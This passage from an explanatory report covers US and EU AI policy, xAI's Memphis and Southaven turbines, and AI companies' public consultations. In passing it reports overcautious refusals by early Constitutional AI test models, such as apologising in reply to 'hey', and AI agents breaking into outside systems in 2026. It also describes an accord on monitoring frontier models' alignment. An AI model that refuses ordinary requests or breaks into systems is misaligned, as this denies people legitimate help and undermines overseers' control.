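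Both arguments support having one federal rule, but the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said this amounted to deciding to "prioritize innovation over everything else". Supporters replied that Congress needed time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, for example, argued for deliberation, describing the moratorium as a way of "getting regulation right over getting it fast". But the moratorium did not require Congress to use the time. Seventeen months after the Senate vote, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, so under the House version people would have had neither state nor federal protection.

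The argument about competition with China also depends on how much state laws slow American developers, and none of the supporters quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee gave an estimate. American companies kept releasing leading models in 2026 while frontier AI laws were coming into force. This suggests that rules on disclosure and incident reporting do not slow them much, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the laws.

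### An executive order instead of a law

Republicans next considered attaching a moratorium to the annual defence bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the idea "controversial", and Cruz told Fox News that the White House was driving the talks. Trump insisted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

On December 11, 2025, with no such standard in place, Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and told federal officials to act against state laws in several ways:

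- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulated commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws. States that had them would lose access to some of the remaining federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
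- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers were to draft a law preempting state rules that conflicted with the order. They had to leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI.

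Those exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law it considers unconstitutional.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A court has to strike it down, or it has to be overridden by Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. Until then, the order works mainly through the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition five months earlier, so Trump was bypassing Congress as well as putting pressure on state legislatures. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

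### How the federal bills changed

During 2026 the main proposals moved from replacing state laws towards adding federal rules on top of them.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House legislative framework, 2026 | Would preempt state AI laws | Not enacted |
| Draft by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), June | Would preempt state laws for three years | Replaced by later bills |
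| FRONTIER Act, first version, July | Would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork | Revised by Trahan |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Pending |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Discussion draft |

AGORA, a database of AI policies, includes the White House framework as *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. When Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act, he promised that it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).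 Here competition with other countries had become a reason to write federal rules as well as to limit state ones. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised version.

None of the three pending bills would preempt state AI laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. AI companies' own proposals for a joint slowdown had left that decision largely to the companies. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

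A federal minimum of this kind addresses only part of the case for a single rule. Voters in every state would get some protection through representatives they elected, but companies would still have to follow any stricter state laws, and a large state could still set rules that affect people elsewhere. Only a federal maximum would prevent both, but it would also stop states from responding to harms that Congress had overlooked.

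Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Trahan (2026), in the opinion piece *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that AI did not seem to have decided many people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, although voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. Hashim's account is more cautious, and Hashim, unlike Trahan, has no seat to defend. If most people voted on other issues, the Democratic victory is weak evidence of which AI rules they want.

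### What the polls asked

Pollsters ask about AI separately from other issues. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | What it asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | About right or keep pace | Too slow or speed up |
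|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 27% | 8% |
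| Fox News, January 23–26 | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 37% | 7% |

The highest and lowest figures come from questions with nearly the same choices, asked within two weeks of each other. Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing down to evaluate safety, which implied that the restriction would end after the evaluation. CBS gave no reason or end point. Someone who favours safety checks but dislikes an open-ended slowdown could choose "slow down" in the first poll and "keep the current pace" in the second. The 22-point gap is too large to be chance, since the two polls' combined margin of error is about 4 points. But nobody tested the two wordings on random halves of one sample, so some of the gap may come from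 how each pollster found respondents.

Smaller differences between the polls may also matter. The Economist/YouGov question mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", although respondents could also answer "about the right pace". AP-NORC included the middle option in its question. Fox News asked about the use of AI in January, before that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Fox News and The Economist polled registered voters, while the others polled all adults.

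Majorities of Republicans told The Economist, AP-NORC and Fox News that AI was moving too fast, but only 41% told CBS that US companies should slow down or stop. Some may think AI is moving too fast but not want American companies to hold back while China continues. Among Democrats, the corresponding figures ranged from 64% to 82% in the polls that reported them.

No more than 8% of respondents in any poll wanted AI to move faster or thought it was moving too slowly, a result that hardly depends on the wording of the question. The polls are therefore good evidence that few Americans feel AI is being held back, but weaker evidence of how many would support a particular slowdown.

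None of the questions mentioned China, how long a slowdown would last, or the medicines it might postpone. In a deliberative process, participants would hear about all of these, question people who disagreed, and have to choose between actual rules. Their support for a slowdown might fall after they considered its drawbacks, or rise after they studied the incidents. A poll records what people think before any of that happens. A legislature can learn from it that the public is worried, but still has to work out what to do.

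### The White House accord

In September 2026, after AI companies called for a joint slowdown, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". About two weeks later, on September 29, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

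1. They monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

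The accord creates no legal duties, though according to its text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

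The original accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are also to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has met these deadlines, which makes the promises somewhat more useful. But there is no deadline for the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on time and receive no findings for a year.

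A company that breaks its commitments mainly risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a false public claim about an audit as a deceptive practice, but that would not penalize the company for weak safety controls. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset it.

No legislature voted on the accord. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) had reported earlier that month that Barack Obama wanted the public involved in decisions about AI and that Kamala Harris wanted federal oversight. None of the accord's four layers includes the public, and the accord does not provide federal oversight, although it may give a future regulator auditors and internal records to build on.

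### The Pentagon's 30 days

The administration set a much firmer deadline for using AI than for auditing it. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In *The 30-Day problem*, an article for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow traces the mandate to a fear that democracies are too slow. In her example, China's government can decide on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday. A democracy has to deal with privacy law, purchasing rules and legislative oversight, which can take months or years.

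Enow points out that the mandate leaves existing law and congressional oversight in place. Congress can question officials, restrict how the military uses AI and refuse to fund it. But it will usually act after deployment, because 30 days is too short for most hearings, let alone a new law. The mandate therefore mainly reduces the time for testing and for objections inside the Pentagon.

Under a 30-day rule, the military would have been using GPT-4o for almost two months before independent experts could read OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, although the Pentagon could have asked for the results privately. An office assistant that drafts memos may need only a month of checks, and its users would benefit from getting it sooner. A system that helps select military targets needs far more checking, and its mistakes can be irreversible.

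Enow doubts that authoritarian governments gain much from acting quickly. She argues that errors last longer without independent scrutiny, as when China's COVID-tracking apps wrongly confined people to their homes. This example shows that haste can cause harm, but not that slower governments do better overall. She is more persuasive in proposing that elected representatives set broad limits in advance and let a standing expert body approve individual systems quickly, subject to audit and review. The deliberation would then happen before the deadline starts to run.

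### The EU postpones its own rules

In the European Union, legislators themselves postponed AI rules they had passed. The AI Act of 2024 treats systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing as high-risk, and requires their developers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

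The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package meant to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to the delay in 2026.

The delay gave companies 16 more months to prepare for most of the rules, but job applicants and borrowers will wait that much longer for protection against badly designed systems. If the standards really were unusable, starting earlier might have produced more paperwork than protection, and the delay will have harmed these people less. Either way, the bodies that made the law also changed it, and the public can identify their members and vote them out.

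### Overriding democracy or expressing it

An elected government is entitled to choose faster AI development, even when polls favour caution. Voters elect representatives partly to weigh matters that a poll question leaves out, such as what China might do, and can remove them if they judge badly. The dispute over state laws is harder because a state legislature that regulates AI and a Congress that overrides it are both elected and both express their voters' wishes.

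A decision to favor speed should then be judged by whether the body that made it had the authority to do so, debated it openly and left voters a way to reverse it. The EU's postponement does well on all three. Congress had the authority to impose the moratorium proposed in 2025, but its supporters put it in a huge budget bill, where it would have received little separate debate. It would also have spanned five House elections. A later Congress could have repealed it, but voters in a single state could not have escaped it by electing different state legislators.

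The December 2025 order has a weaker claim. Trump had won a national election, which no state legislator has, and he may fairly ask courts to rule on state laws. But generally only Congress can decide that states should stop regulating AI, and the Senate had just declined to. Using federal money to get the same result looks more like overriding Congress. The Pentagon's mandate falls more clearly within the president's ordinary control of the military, and Congress can still change it.

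From January 2027 the president and Congress may disagree about how fast AI should be developed, and each could cite an election result in support. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even with the 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats that Hashim thought possible on the morning after the vote, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Congress would then be writing the rules in a hurry too. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), much as Cruz tried to do with the budget. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects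 the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow.

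## xAI's Memphis data centre and its neighbours

Once a power plant is running, the people who live beside it cannot easily get it shut down, whereas a legislature can repeal a law on AI. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took about four months to turn an empty oven factory in South Memphis, Tennessee, into Colossus, a data centre for training its chatbot Grok. It powered the site with gas turbines that had no air permits, then did much the same across the state line in Mississippi, where a federal court is now considering whether xAI broke the law.

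Formerly enslaved people founded Boxtown, the neighbourhood closest to Colossus, after the Civil War. Wittenberg (2025) reports in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* that more than 90% of the residents in Boxtown's ZIP code are Black and that the median household income is $36,000. The ZIP code also contains more than 17 industrial facilities that report toxic pollution.

### From private talks to a federal lawsuit

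The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, courted xAI in spring 2024. Its president, Ted Townsend, and the head of the city's utility signed nondisclosure agreements and helped the company plan its power supply. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, who represents the district on the City Council, first heard of the project on the evening news on June 5, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). Musk said the supercomputer, Colossus, took 122 days "from start to finish" and came online over the Labor Day weekend. If so, work began around the start of May, about a month before Cooper-Sutton heard of the project.

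Many of the later dates below come from *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous compilation of permits and court filings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The Chamber announces the project, and gas turbines begin to arrive |
| August 2024 | Environmental groups ask the county to act; it replies that it has no authority over the turbines |
| Early September 2024 | Colossus comes online |
| November 2024 | The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, approves 150 megawatts from the grid |
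| January 2025 | xAI applies for an air permit for 15 permanent turbines |
| July 2, 2025 | The county grants the permit |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2 |
| December 15, 2025 | A county board rejects an appeal against the Memphis permit |
| March 10, 2026 | Mississippi permits 41 permanent turbines in Southaven |
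| April 14, 2026 | The civil rights organisation NAACP sues over the Southaven turbines |
| October 2026 | A federal judge refuses to dismiss the suit |

Residents could not get a reliable count of the Memphis turbines. Officials first suggested there were 18, and xAI's application listed 15. In March 2025 environmental groups photographed 35 from the air. Mayor Paul Young said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken from the air in late April showed 33 giving off significant heat.

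### How the permit process works

Most companies in Tennessee apply to the state for an air permit, but Shelby County, which includes Memphis, issues its own, as Tennessee Division of Air Pollution Control's *Title V Construction Permit* explains. The process normally runs as follows:

1. **Application.** The company describes its equipment and expected emissions before building anything.
2. **Review.** The county health department decides which limits and pollution controls to require. A "major" source of pollution faces stricter rules.
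3. **Comment.** The department publishes a notice, accepts written comments for 30 days and may hold a hearing.
4. **Decision.** It answers the comments and grants or refuses a construction permit.
5. **Appeal.** Opponents can go to the Air Pollution Control Board, whose members the city and county mayors appoint.
6. **Operation.** The company applies to convert its construction permit into an operating permit, and the public can comment again. Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) shows that xAI's affiliate reached this step in April 2026 and reduced its request from 15 turbines to 12.

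xAI took the first step about half a year after it began running turbines. The delay mattered because the permit required equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. The controls reduce their concentration in the exhaust to 2 parts per million, compared with 9 to 25 for the uncontrolled turbines, a cut of 78% to 92%. The company's consultant said that it would install the controls only after the county approved the permit.

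The hearings also came late:

| Hearing | What officials could still decide | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, April 25, 2025 | Whether to permit 15 turbines | Colossus had been running for almost eight months |
| Memphis, June 25–26, 2025 | Whether to permit a water-recycling plant | Colossus was already using drinking water |
| Memphis appeal, December 15, 2025 | Whether the air permit should stand | xAI had removed the temporary turbines |
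| Mississippi, February 17, 2026 | Whether to permit 41 permanent turbines | 27 temporary turbines were already in place |

At the April hearing, Michelle Taylor, the county's health director, said her office had learned of the turbines when environmental lawyers asked for a copy of the permit. Townsend maintained that her department had been involved "from day one". An xAI executive read a statement and left before the public comments began, ProPublica reports. The county later granted the permit without publicly explaining why.

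### Did the turbines need permits first?

xAI's consultant argued that temporary turbines could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The county went further on the day it granted the permit. It declared that temporary turbines of any size were "nonroad engines", a legal category for movable equipment, and so fell outside the rules for stationary sources.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the NAACP, replied that federal law excludes an engine from that category if it is subject to the emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and the smallest at Colossus could burn about 60 million. On this reading, it makes no difference how long a turbine stays or whether it sits on a trailer. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental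 Protection Agency (EPA), argued that at least seven of the turbines needed permits from the start because xAI planned to keep them permanently.

The classification also affected how strictly the county regulated the permanent turbines. On their own, the 15 could emit about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, well below the 250 tons that would make the site a major source. But SELC calculated that 11 other turbines still on site when the county granted the permit could emit at least 560 tons. If the county had counted them, xAI would have had to use the best available controls and study the site's effect on the surrounding air.

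The appeal board ruled for xAI without settling the question. Tri-State Defender reports that it voted 6–1 after a seven-hour hearing, partly because xAI had removed the temporary turbines. By then, the company had used them for as long as it needed them in Memphis. Its lawyer called the law on such turbines "clear as mud", and SELC complained that the board had not considered the merits.

A month later the EPA issued a rule that gave each side something. It classed temporary turbines as stationary sources with their own emission standards, and a turbine left in place for more than 24 months would not count as temporary for any of that time (EPA, 2026). The nonroad exemption will be unavailable until the agency writes separate standards for portable turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. But the rule also exempts some smaller turbines from needing a federal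 operating permit, and *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clark Hill, presents the rule as good news for developers.

The Mississippi case has gone better for the neighbours. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to let it intervene and to dismiss the suit, arguing that the NAACP could not sue if the government objected, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. Judge Debra Brown refused in October. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's clean-air plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which draws on press reports. The ruling undermines xAI's main argument for an exemption, but it does not apply to Memphis or decide whether the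 company broke the law.

### What a few months were worth

Musk said that xAI needed the turbines to get Grok 3 running in time for its launch in February 2025. The factory's substation could supply only 8 megawatts immediately, while Colossus needed 150. Townsend described the competition in AI as "a race," and xAI had entered it in 2023, well after OpenAI and Google.

The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. At that rate, a 150-megawatt site would earn $750–900 million in six months, roughly the time the county took to review xAI's application. This is only a rough guide, because revenue is not profit and xAI was mainly training its own model, not renting out computers.

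Following the rules might not have delayed Colossus by the full six months. xAI chose the site in March 2024, so a six-month review that began then would have ended in September, when Colossus opened. The company would still have needed time to install the turbines, and opponents might have prolonged the review. But an early application would have made the project public while it could still be changed.

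Fines may do little to discourage this kind of haste. The Mississippi suit seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Even if the court counted each of the original 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Cleanview's lower estimate implies revenue of about $11 million a day from the 400 megawatts that xAI had installed in Southaven by September 2025. The NAACP is also asking for an order to stop running the turbines, which would hurt the company much more.

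Competitive pressure explains this hurry better than the opportunity cost of delay, since people had other chatbots until Grok 3 came out. The wider benefit may have grown since, because Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all the computing capacity at the first Colossus. The Justice Department also argues that closing the Southaven plant would endanger national security, since the Pentagon uses Grok. That gives the public some interest in keeping the plant running now, but it doesn't show that the first turbines had to start without controls.

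### Who gained and who paid locally

xAI sought no tax breaks in Memphis, and the Chamber expected it to pay tens of millions of dollars in local property taxes in the first year and as much as $100 million in the next. The Center Square's *Memphis leaders excited about revenue from xAI but lawsuit looms* describes a plan to spend a quarter of the city's revenue from xAI on roads, pavements and housing, mostly within five miles of the site. If that revenue were $32 million, a figure quoted in The Daily Memphian's *Colossus*, the neighbourhoods would get $8 million. Cleanview estimates that a 150-megawatt data centre earns about that much in two days.

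The project would create few jobs for a $12 billion investment. The city's utility predicted 300 and the Chamber about 500. In September 2024 xAI listed 37 openings, most of them in California.

xAI has promised a wastewater plant that could eventually benefit the area by saving drinking water. Colossus needs about a million gallons of water a day for cooling, 3% of the capacity of the wellfield that also supplies residents. The $80 million plant would clean wastewater for xAI and two neighbouring industrial sites. The State of Tennessee's *Public Hearing for SOP-24025* (2025) gives its capacity as 13.5 million gallons a day, so it could save far more drinking water than Colossus uses. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, work on the plant began in August 2025, but Musk later put it on hold until Colossus 2 was finished.

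Residents also worried about electricity, because winter storms had forced TVA to impose rolling blackouts in 2022. The city's utility said xAI would not affect their supply, partly because the company could switch to its gas turbines when demand was high. Switching to the turbines protects the grid but burns more gas nearby.

Noise is a more noticeable problem in Southaven. By July 2026 Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Gaffney describes a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall hardly muffles. One resident said the noise keeps her children awake, but her husband earns $21 an hour and she doubts they could afford to move. People in the suburb filed a proposed class action over the noise in June, and Lieff Cabraser (2026) announced another in September for residents of southern Memphis.

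### What the air tests found

SELC used manufacturers' specifications to estimate that the 35 Memphis turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The estimate does not show how much people breathed. The county had no permanent monitor in the nearest neighbourhoods before xAI arrived, so nobody has a good baseline.

The City of Memphis had the air tested at three places on June 13 and 16, 2025, and announced that the tests had found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants. xAI welcomed the results, but SELC called the analysis flawed. Krystal Pollitt, an epidemiologist at Yale, told MLK50 (2025) that the wind would not have carried xAI's exhaust to the monitor in Boxtown. The city also did not test for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, although the county already had a serious ozone problem. These two days of tests are therefore weak evidence that the air was safe.

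*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, an article in The Conversation by University of Memphis researchers, offers better evidence for xAI's side. The researchers put the company's reported emissions into a computer model of how pollution spreads and found that fine particles, which can lodge deep in the lungs, would increase by about 1%. Satellite measurements of particles before and after the opening showed no significant change. But the model relied on xAI's own figures and assumed that the turbines worked normally. The researchers also compared the model with two days of laboratory tests from June 2025. These were apparently the city's tests, and if so, the comparison has the same weaknesses as those tests.

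A separate satellite analysis for TIME by researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis rose by only 3% after June 2024, but peak levels right around the site rose by 79%. The two universities' findings are compatible, since short bursts of pollution can harm someone with asthma while barely changing the average. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change came from xAI.

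Residents then placed their own monitors. Stephenson (2026) reports in *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* that average fine-particle levels at three sites exceeded the EPA's annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre between November 2025 and March 2026. One site averaged more than 15. The county objected that the monitors did not meet federal standards, though the researchers had spent a month checking them against approved ones. The EPA limit also applies to an annual average, while these readings covered only the winter, and the researchers had not yet traced where the particles came from.

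The Memphis turbines probably made little difference to average particle levels in air that was already bad. Their effect on ozone and on short peaks is much less certain. None of this is reassuring about Southaven, where the turbines have more than four times the capacity. They emit more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution*.

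### Where residents had more power

Memphians had few ways to intervene. The factory already had industrial zoning, so xAI did not need the council to rezone the site. Because the company asked for no tax breaks, elected officials had no subsidy to vote on. The air permit was therefore the residents' main chance to influence the project before it opened, but the county decided the first turbines did not need one.

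The voters elsewhere who restricted data centres by ballot in November 2026 had a stronger position, because a binding ballot measure applies whether or not a developer wants a subsidy and can set conditions before construction starts. Residents of Maricopa County in Arizona and Prince William County in Virginia have similarly used zoning to resist data centres. Wittenberg recounts that local opposition in Memphis had earlier stopped an oil pipeline planned to run through and around Boxtown, after the City Council passed a law restricting such development.

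A local veto can also move the harm to someone else. Bobby White of the Chamber warned residents against letting companies slip across the border to Mississippi. xAI built Colossus 2 in Memphis but put its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, whose residents cannot vote for the Memphis council or the county officials who regulate Memphis's air. A state or federal rule requiring permits before any large turbine starts would protect both communities, and companies would gain less by crossing the state line.

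## Public consultations run by AI companies

By law, people in Memphis got a hearing on xAI's turbines, though it came late. AI companies that consult the public about their models do so voluntarily, and they usually choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. In four exercises between 2023 and 2025, companies and researchers asked several thousand people how AI should behave. The answers led to a few small changes, but no company let participants decide whether or when to release a product.

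### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help write the rules for AI systems. Each experiment had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI suggested questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and how it should discuss the views of public figures. OpenAI's announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), describes the experiments as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions".

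OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications and planned to notify the winners by July 14. The winning teams then had 14 weeks, until October 20, to test their ideas and publish a report. They recruited their own participants and used very different methods. One team built a chatbot that presented people with scenarios and summarised their values on cards for them to check. Another gave participants tokens to spread across many statements to show how strongly they felt about each.

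OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that in one team's sessions with US participants, every proposed guideline, even on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, struggled to transcribe its discussions because speech recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

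OpenAI did not name any product it had changed because of the grants. It created a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models.

### How Anthropic turned votes into training

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges responses against a written list of principles called a constitution. Employees had compiled the list in use in 2023, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) therefore asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative.

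For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey firm recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match them by race. To take part, people had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In trials without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. The paper assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it at home. The sample probably overrepresented people interested in AI, and it left out those who knew little about it but might still feel its effects.

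Participants used Polis, an open-source website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Before adding a statement, participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if fewer were available. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

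If each vote took ten seconds, a typical participant would have spent about six minutes voting. Participants did not have to hear evidence or answer opposing arguments, so the process was closer to an opinion poll in which respondents can write some of the questions than to deliberation.

The researchers next used software to sort participants by how they had voted, and found two groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group would agree with it:

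consensus score = *P*(agree, group A) × *P*(agree, group B)

A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other, so 90% and 80% agreement gives 0.72. In the raw data, the groups had 708 and 386 members. If everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.50, even though 82% of all participants supported it. This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the questions on which people most need to compromise. For example, the constitution left out both a statement that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty before collective welfare.

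The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then kept the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% and 80% support would just have missed it. They matched the number of ideas to make training more likely to work and the two constitutions easier to compare, but as a result, the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how many public statements were included.

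They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a grader model compared two responses to a prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices trained a preference model, which supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic trained two small models in this way, one on the public constitution and one on the company's own constitution, and kept everything else the same. Early versions were so heavily trained to avoid harm that they could answer "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight.

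About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid. Huang and colleagues compared the models on several tests. Two of the measures below are Elo scores, ratings based on which of two models people preferred in conversation.

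| Measure | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Bias in nine social categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

Anthropic announced that it found no significant differences in helpfulness or harmlessness. In the later paper, Huang and colleagues describe the harmlessness gap as barely statistically significant. The gap is also small, since a 22-point lead means people would prefer Anthropic's standard model about 53% of the time.

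The reduction in bias was clearer, but no test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic called a likely mistake because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. Some results suggested that the principles had an effect. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political survey questions, however, the public model seemed to refuse more often. Its answers were also slightly less representative of every political group, which may be because participants had asked for impartiality.

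The public constitution did not replace the one Anthropic used in its products. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company added one principle from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3, announced in March 2024. Under this principle, the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023. CIP had hoped that developers would build processes like this one into their main models. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped Anthropic with the 2026 version of the constitution, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

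### Ranking replies and discussing agents

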